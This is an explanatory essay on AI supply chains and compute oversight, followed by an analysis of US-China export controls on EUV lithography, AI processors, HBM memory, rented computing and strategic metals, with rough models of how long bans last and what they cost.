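*AI Supply Chains: An Emerging Ecosystem of AI Actors, Products, and Services* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematical results and experiments to study AI supply chains, which it represents as graphs of models and datasets. In one example, one tool reads scanned text and a second extracts information from it. A third system uses this information to predict the quality of job candidates, and a hiring tool uses the prediction.

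Their first case study concerns explanations. Suppose the law entitles a rejected applicant to know which facts counted against them. The hiring company can explain how it used the predicted quality score, but it needs its suppliers to explain the score itself. Hopkins and colleagues found that explanations become less faithful as the chain gets longer and as more components feed into it. If each of three steps preserved 90% of an explanation's accuracy, for example, only $0.9^3$, or 73%, would remain at the end. (The 90% is an illustration and doesn't come from their experiments.)

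In the second case study, Hopkins and colleagues found that building an upstream model to meet one definition of fairness changes the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in models that other companies adapt from it, even if those companies use a different definition. A downstream developer can't always undo an upstream choice and may not know about it.

Upstream rules can therefore affect users, but not necessarily in the way the regulator intended. A fairness requirement for OpenAI could affect a hiring tool built on its model without making the tool fair by employment law's standard. Regulators would still need to test finished products. They should also collect explanations directly from each company, because the last company in the chain can't reliably reconstruct the others' explanations.

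The evidence comes from only two case studies, which Hopkins and colleagues call illustrative. Fairness may also behave differently from safety features such as refusing to help with weapons. The study also leaves computing out of its graphs, so it doesn't test whether rules for cloud providers or chipmakers affect the final product.

### Objections to overseeing computing

Some critics worry that cloud companies would have to spy on their customers. Hospitals, law firms and governments use the same data centres as AI developers, and detailed reports about anyone's work could leak. Sastry and colleagues take this risk seriously and would exempt small-scale and non-AI computing. Reports could include only the customer's identity, the number of processors and the dates, which cloud companies already need for billing.

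That answer works well for basic reports but less well for anything that requires looking at the work itself, such as checking whether a customer is training a model or running one. Sastry and colleagues suggest monitoring methods that would reveal only the answer to such a question, but these need more research. SWIFT's history is also a warning, because bankers built it to send payment messages cheaply and a government later used it to gather intelligence in secret. A law that limits what the regulator may collect is therefore safer than a promise to use the data sparingly.

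Others fear giving too much power to the overseer, or to companies that are already large. A government that knows about every big training run could favour its friends or punish its critics, and its power to withhold computing would make this worse. Sastry and colleagues propose guardrails including legal safeguards and a rule that authorities restrict computing in advance only for risks serious enough to justify it. It also helps to separate the power to receive reports from the power to withhold computing, so that the agency that receives reports can't cut off a customer unless a court or another agency agrees.

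Reporting requirements can favor large companies. If reporting costs $2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $20 million. A high reporting threshold spares most small firms. The largest cloud providers also develop AI models or invest in companies that do, so if the law makes Google ask cloud customers what they are training, Google learns about its competitors' plans. Customers could avoid this by sending those details straight to the regulator. Sastry and two other main contributors to the paper worked at OpenAI when they published it, so it's reasonable to look carefully at who would benefit from their proposals, though the paper lists concentration of power among the risks.

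A third difficulty is that many developers own their hardware. Google trains models in its own data centres, and SpaceXAI has a large computing centre in Memphis. If 70% of frontier computing were rented, and the three largest clouds had 63% of the rentals, reports from those clouds would cover only

$$0.70 \times 0.63 \approx 44\%$$

of the total. Executive Order 14110 dealt with this by requiring reports from any company that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not it rented the cluster out. A company that reports on itself has no independent witness, but its purchases still appear in chipmakers' records and its electricity use in the local utility's.

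The hardest objection to answer is that AI training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every $d$ years, and a model with that ability now needs $m$ times as much as the reporting threshold. The model falls below the threshold after

$$d \times \log_2 m$$

years. With a halving time of one year and a model at ten times the threshold, this takes about 3.3 years. After that, a developer could train an equally capable model without reporting it.

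A fixed threshold would still catch the newest and most capable models. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months. If that continued for the same 3.3 years, the largest runs would grow from 10 times the threshold to about 1,000 times. Oversight of computing therefore gives regulators a few years to study a new ability and prepare defences before it becomes cheap.

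Overseeing computing power doesn't help with specialised models that are dangerous but didn't need much of it. Sastry and colleagues accept that other kinds of regulation would have to deal with those.

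## Where does cutting off supply work, and for how long?

When a government cuts customers off from a supplier, the customers immediately start looking for a replacement, and their own government may retaliate. Since 2019 the United States and its allies have restricted China's access to lithography machines, AI processors, memory and rented computing. China has restricted exports of metals that electronics makers need. Some of these restrictions have lasted for years, and others ended within weeks.

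### Counting what a ban achieves

The formula that compares time to recover with time to survive also gives the effect of a ban, with one more term for the cost to the country that imposes it:

$$E = \ell\,(T - B) - C$$

Here $\ell$ is the value of the output the target loses each month, $B$ is the number of months its stocks last, $T$ is the number of months until substitutes or evasion restore its output, and $C$ is the added cost term.

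Suppose a country makes 100,000 AI processors a month, worth $10,000 each, and a rival bans sales of the memory they need. The target has six months of memory in stock. After that, smuggled memory covers a fifth of its needs, and three years after the ban a domestic company can supply everything. The lost output is worth

$$0.8 \times \$1\text{ billion} \times (36 - 6) = \$24\text{ billion}.$$

The rival's memory makers lose $150 million of sales a month, or $5.4 billion over the three years. The target retaliates with a ban on metals, which costs the rival $6 billion in the first year. Overall, the target loses $12.6 billion more than the rival. If the domestic company had been ready after 18 months, the target would have lost $9.6 billion and the rival $8.7 billion, a difference of only $0.9 billion.

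The rival's memory makers may also never win those customers back. If they don't, their losses of $150 million a month would use up the whole $12.6 billion within seven years of the substitute's arrival.

The subtraction counts each dollar the target loses as a dollar gained by the other side. A government that fears the military use of AI may give those losses more weight, and accept a ban that looks like a bad deal in financial terms.

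### Lithography: seven years without an EUV machine

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. No EUV machine has entered China since the Dutch blocked a sale in 2019, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

Chinese foundries relied on older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead, importing about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's seven-nanometre chips to DUV machines that its companies stockpiled before the restrictions. A stock of machines lasts much longer than a stock of helium because production doesn't use the machines up. They can keep a factory running for years, but they don't enable it to make the next generation of chips. TSMC began seven-nanometre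 production in 2018 and now makes two-nanometre chips. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity below seven nanometres is more than 11 times Huawei and SMIC's capacity at seven nanometres.

China has started to build its own immersion machines, the best type of DUV machine. A state-owned company in Shanghai planned about five for 2026 and 20 for 2027, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML installs in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Delays to parts from Japan limited the 2026 figure, so a further export ban could also slow China's effort to replace ASML's machines. The bank UBS expects volume production within two to five years, but no Chinese EUV machine within ten, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

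A prototype EUV machine has existed in Shenzhen since early 2025. It produces EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer when Tom's Hardware described it in August 2026. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, compared with about 600 watts for ASML's production sources. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put the Langdao Silex source three to five years from mass production. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that such announcements may partly be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

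The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used ASML's history to estimate when China will print chips commercially with its own EUV machines. One estimate is based on the 23 years between the start of the industry's EUV programme in 1997 and TSMC's first commercial use for five-nanometre chips in 2020. If the Chinese effort began between 2015 and 2021 and took as long, it would reach commercial use between 2038 and 2044. The other estimate compares the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which were 12 to 14 years from commercial use. Adding that interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

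These dates are compatible with a first working chip in 2030, since ASML also took more than a decade to get from its early machines to commercial production. But the forecast rests on the history of one company. China could move faster than ASML did, because its engineers already know which light source works, have hired former ASML staff and have generous state funding. But ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and one weak supplier can hold up the whole machine. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings used even with older DUV machines. The mid-2030s seems a reasonable guess for commercial production, which would mean that the 2019 ban had worked for more than 15 years.

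### AI processors: fewer, and hungrier for power

China can replace an AI processor sooner than an EUV machine, because Huawei already designs processors and SMIC can make them. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 China will produce enough processor dies (bare pieces of silicon) for 1.2 million Huawei Ascend chips if few dies work and AI gets a quarter of the seven-nanometre capacity. If half the dies work and AI gets half the capacity, the estimate exceeds 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and each is more powerful than an Ascend.

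Huawei's system also needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing. China has plenty of electricity, so it can afford this better than most countries. By 2030, Rhodium expects it to have enough for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American chips, which would support the equivalent of

$$\frac{280}{2.5} = 112\text{ gigawatts}$$

with Chinese ones. Electricity can make up for inefficient processors but not for missing ones. Huawei brought the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by three quarters but admitted that supply can't keep up with demand, as Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported.

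Even so, domestic companies are taking over the Chinese market. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate it, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect nearly all processors to be Chinese. But a large domestic share doesn't prove that the controls failed, because there could still be a severe shortage. If buyers wanted 10 million processors and got 2 million, 1.8 million of them from domestic firms, the domestic share would be 90%.

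Some Chinese developers have also gained access to American processors through other countries. In July 2026 White House official Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese model developer Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model, but Nvidia's chief executive disputes this (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). One accusation is not enough to tell how much computing China gets this way, but it fits Rhodium's view that smuggling and foreign rentals have helped Chinese developers stay close to the frontier with far less hardware at home.

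### Memory: the control that is biting now

The United States banned HBM sales to China in December 2024. The ban had little visible effect at first because Huawei and others had stocks of foreign memory. CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary working memory, aimed to mass-produce an older type of HBM in 2026, but *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. Huawei ships some HBM under its own name but doesn't say who makes it.

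*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Huawei asked prospective customers for its Ascend 960DT to supply their own HBM. This is strong evidence of a shortage, since a chipmaker wouldn't normally leave its customers to find an essential part. The global memory shortage probably makes the ban more effective, because any supplier willing to break it can sell to other buyers at high prices.

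In February, Huawei's researchers are due to present a custom memory design with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard. A conference paper doesn't show that Huawei can mass-produce the design. If it can't, a memory shortage could keep the supply of Ascend chips far below the 6 million in Rhodium's most favourable case, which counts dies but not memory.

### Rented computing and slower model releases

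Chinese developers could rent Nvidia processors abroad until the American rule of 19 November 2026 began to require licences. The rule also serves as a tool of oversight. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

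If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would advance half as fast and fall another six months behind its rivals every year. The effect could be smaller if Moonshot improved each release more or rented from operators that ignore the rule. The estimate is also a forecast by unnamed people, made when Moonshot would benefit from a softer rule. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag for Chinese models at up to nine months.

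The rule has costs outside China too. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen by 7%, to $7.19, in under a month. Lost Chinese demand may explain part of that fall, though other things also affect rental prices.

### Distillation as a way round the chip limits

A developer that is short of processors can copy some of a rival's work through distillation. It sends the rival's stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival has already run the expensive experiments, so the developer needs less computing power to reach a similar level.

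Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Fable is unlikely to have been the main source of K3's abilities. It was suspended in June, so it had been on public sale for only about three weeks in total when K3 drew wide attention in mid-July. Moonshot may have distilled other models for longer.

Distillation replaces a dependence on American chips with a dependence on American models, which their owners can also restrict. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay it, and that the new computing rule could push it into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models three or four times its size. If independent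 tests confirm this, efficient design will have offset some of the effect of the restrictions.

### China's controls on metals

China has used its own position further upstream. Its main controls now stand as follows:

| Control | Began | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for gallium and germanium | 2023 | In force |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended since November 2025, now until 27 January 2027; sales to military users still banned |
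| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and for foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Announced October 2025 | Suspended since November 2025, now until 10 January 2027 |

Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) describes the terms of the ban on the first group of metals, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the part aimed at military users stayed in force. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) traces the pause in rare-earth controls to a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in South Korea. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that this pause doesn't cover the April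 2025 licences.

The price of germanium rose from a little over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to nearly $5,000 by September 2025. There is little sign that this slowed the AI industry, which is to be expected because germanium makes up a tiny share of its costs. The ban was in force for most of 2025, yet American AI companies spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones that year, up from five times in 2022 and 2023.

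The rare-earth licences did more damage, mainly to carmakers. Dysprosium and terbium help magnets keep their strength in hot motors. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it ran out of magnets. Chipmaking machines also contain these magnets.

China got concessions in return for easing supply. In late May 2025 the United States started requiring licences for sales of chip design software to China, and it dropped the requirement about five weeks later as part of a deal on rare earths. The truce of November 2025 suspended the American rule on majority-owned companies, a rule that had helped to set off the Nexperia dispute. China's October controls were useful to it without taking full effect. They would have required a licence for magnets and related products made anywhere if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up 0.1% of the materials. Rhodium Group doubts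 that China could enforce this everywhere but thinks the threat of selective enforcement might be enough.

New capacity has been slow to follow. The US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. But a rare-earth mine outside China takes on average about eight years to develop, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Rhodium cites. Germanium could come sooner from existing producers in the United States, Canada and Belgium if data-centre companies committed to buying it.

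### Have the controls bought years or paid for substitutes?

The AI Futures Project and CSIS make the strongest case that control of a few upstream nodes has delayed China. China has spent heavily on lithography for years, but neither organization expects it to catch up soon. In *The Endless Chip War*, Kumar (2026) argues that denying chips to the Soviet Union crippled its precision weapons and its economy, and led to its defeat in the Cold War. The comparison with China is loose, because the Soviet economy had many other problems and never had an electronics industry like China's.

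Chinese chip executives provide better evidence because they have no reason to flatter American policy. According to TrendForce, they named design software, wafers and manufacturing equipment as the targets of American containment. In March 2026 the heads of several leading Chinese companies jointly called their country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

Critics reply that the bans created the competitors they were meant to prevent. IO+'s *China's all or nothing race for chip independence* (2025) describes the blockade as a catalyst for the EUV project. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who would gain from selling more chips to China, called export controls a failure in 2025. The critics' best evidence is that Chinese chip factories raised the domestic share of their equipment purchases from about 10% to 35% in three years. Sales in China by the five largest foreign toolmakers have shrunk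 by about 3% a year since mid-2024, while sales by the five largest Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36%. YMTC, which makes storage chips, bought roughly half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022. It is now moving to mostly Chinese tools and had 13% of the world market for storage chips in early 2026.

China wanted independence before the controls, as its main lithography company dates from 2002 and its "Made in China 2025" plan from 2015. But the controls changed how customers behaved. The AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese executive who said in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to use domestic lithography in its factory. Once foreign machines were unavailable, trying a worse domestic one made more sense.

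On present evidence, the critics are right about etching and deposition tools, where Chinese suppliers account for more than 40% of domestic purchases, but not yet about lithography, where they account for 18%, mostly machines for older chips and packaging. The cost to ASML also looks bearable so far. China's share of its system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, but other customers bought so much that ASML raised its sales forecast.

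If Chinese factories get good results from 20 domestic immersion machines in 2027, and the Shenzhen prototype prints working chips by 2028, export controls will have delayed China much less than their defenders expect. If neither has happened by 2030, the argument that bans mainly speed up replacement will look weak for lithography.

The release dates of Moonshot's next models will test whether cutting off rented computing works. If Moonshot keeps to its old schedule, it will release a successor to Kimi K3 around January 2027. A release then would prove little, because data centres with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February to get licences. The gap between that model and the following one will be more informative if outsiders can tell whether Moonshot still had American chips.

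### Which measure explains the controls that worked

| Control | HHI | Time to replace | Main way round it | Effect on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 10,000 | Probably into the 2030s | Older machines | Chinese chips several generations behind |
| AI processors | At least 7,396 | Partly replaced already | Smuggling, foreign rental | Fewer and less efficient processors |
| HBM | 4,174 | Unknown; no volume production yet | Stocks | Shortage at Huawei |
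| Rented computing | 1,410 (all cloud) | Depends on Chinese chips | Other operators | Slower releases expected |
| Gallium | 9,804 | A few years | Stocks, other producers | No known halt |
| Rare earths | 8,100 | About eight years for a new mine | Licences, stocks | No known halt |

Concentration by firm explains little here. HBM's HHI is less than half of gallium's, yet losing HBM has hurt AI chipmaking more. The HBM ban works because all three large makers are in countries that follow or must obey American rules. Counting them as one supplier would raise HBM's HHI to nearly 10,000, but by that method almost every control in the table would score about the same.

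Centrality is a worse guide to damage. ASML ranked last by centrality among Graham and colleagues' eight bottlenecks, although its machines are the hardest to replace. A supplier's number of direct customers may still help predict evasion. ASML sells EUV machines to a handful of companies and services them, so it would notice if one went missing. Nvidia's processors pass through many more hands, and smugglers can move them in ordinary server shipments.

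Time to recover fits best, since it separates EUV machines from gallium, which score almost the same on concentration. It doesn't explain why some bans ended long before anyone had found a substitute. A ban lasts only until the first of three things happens:

$$T = \min\left(T_{\text{substitute}},\; T_{\text{evasion}},\; T_{\text{deal}}\right)$$

China would have needed years to replace American chip design software, but a deal ended the restriction on selling it to China after five weeks. The ban on selling EUV machines to China has stayed in place through seven years of negotiations, probably in part because ASML can sell them elsewhere. Six controls are too few for a proper test, and most are recent.

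The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would bar five Chinese chipmakers from buying immersion lithography machines and stop foreign companies from servicing the ones they have, which would threaten existing production as well as growth. Replacing the machines would take China a long time, but Rhodium Group expects that China could respond by restricting supplies of tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, which toolmakers everywhere need. If it did, the ban might end in a deal well before Chinese companies had learned to build the machines.
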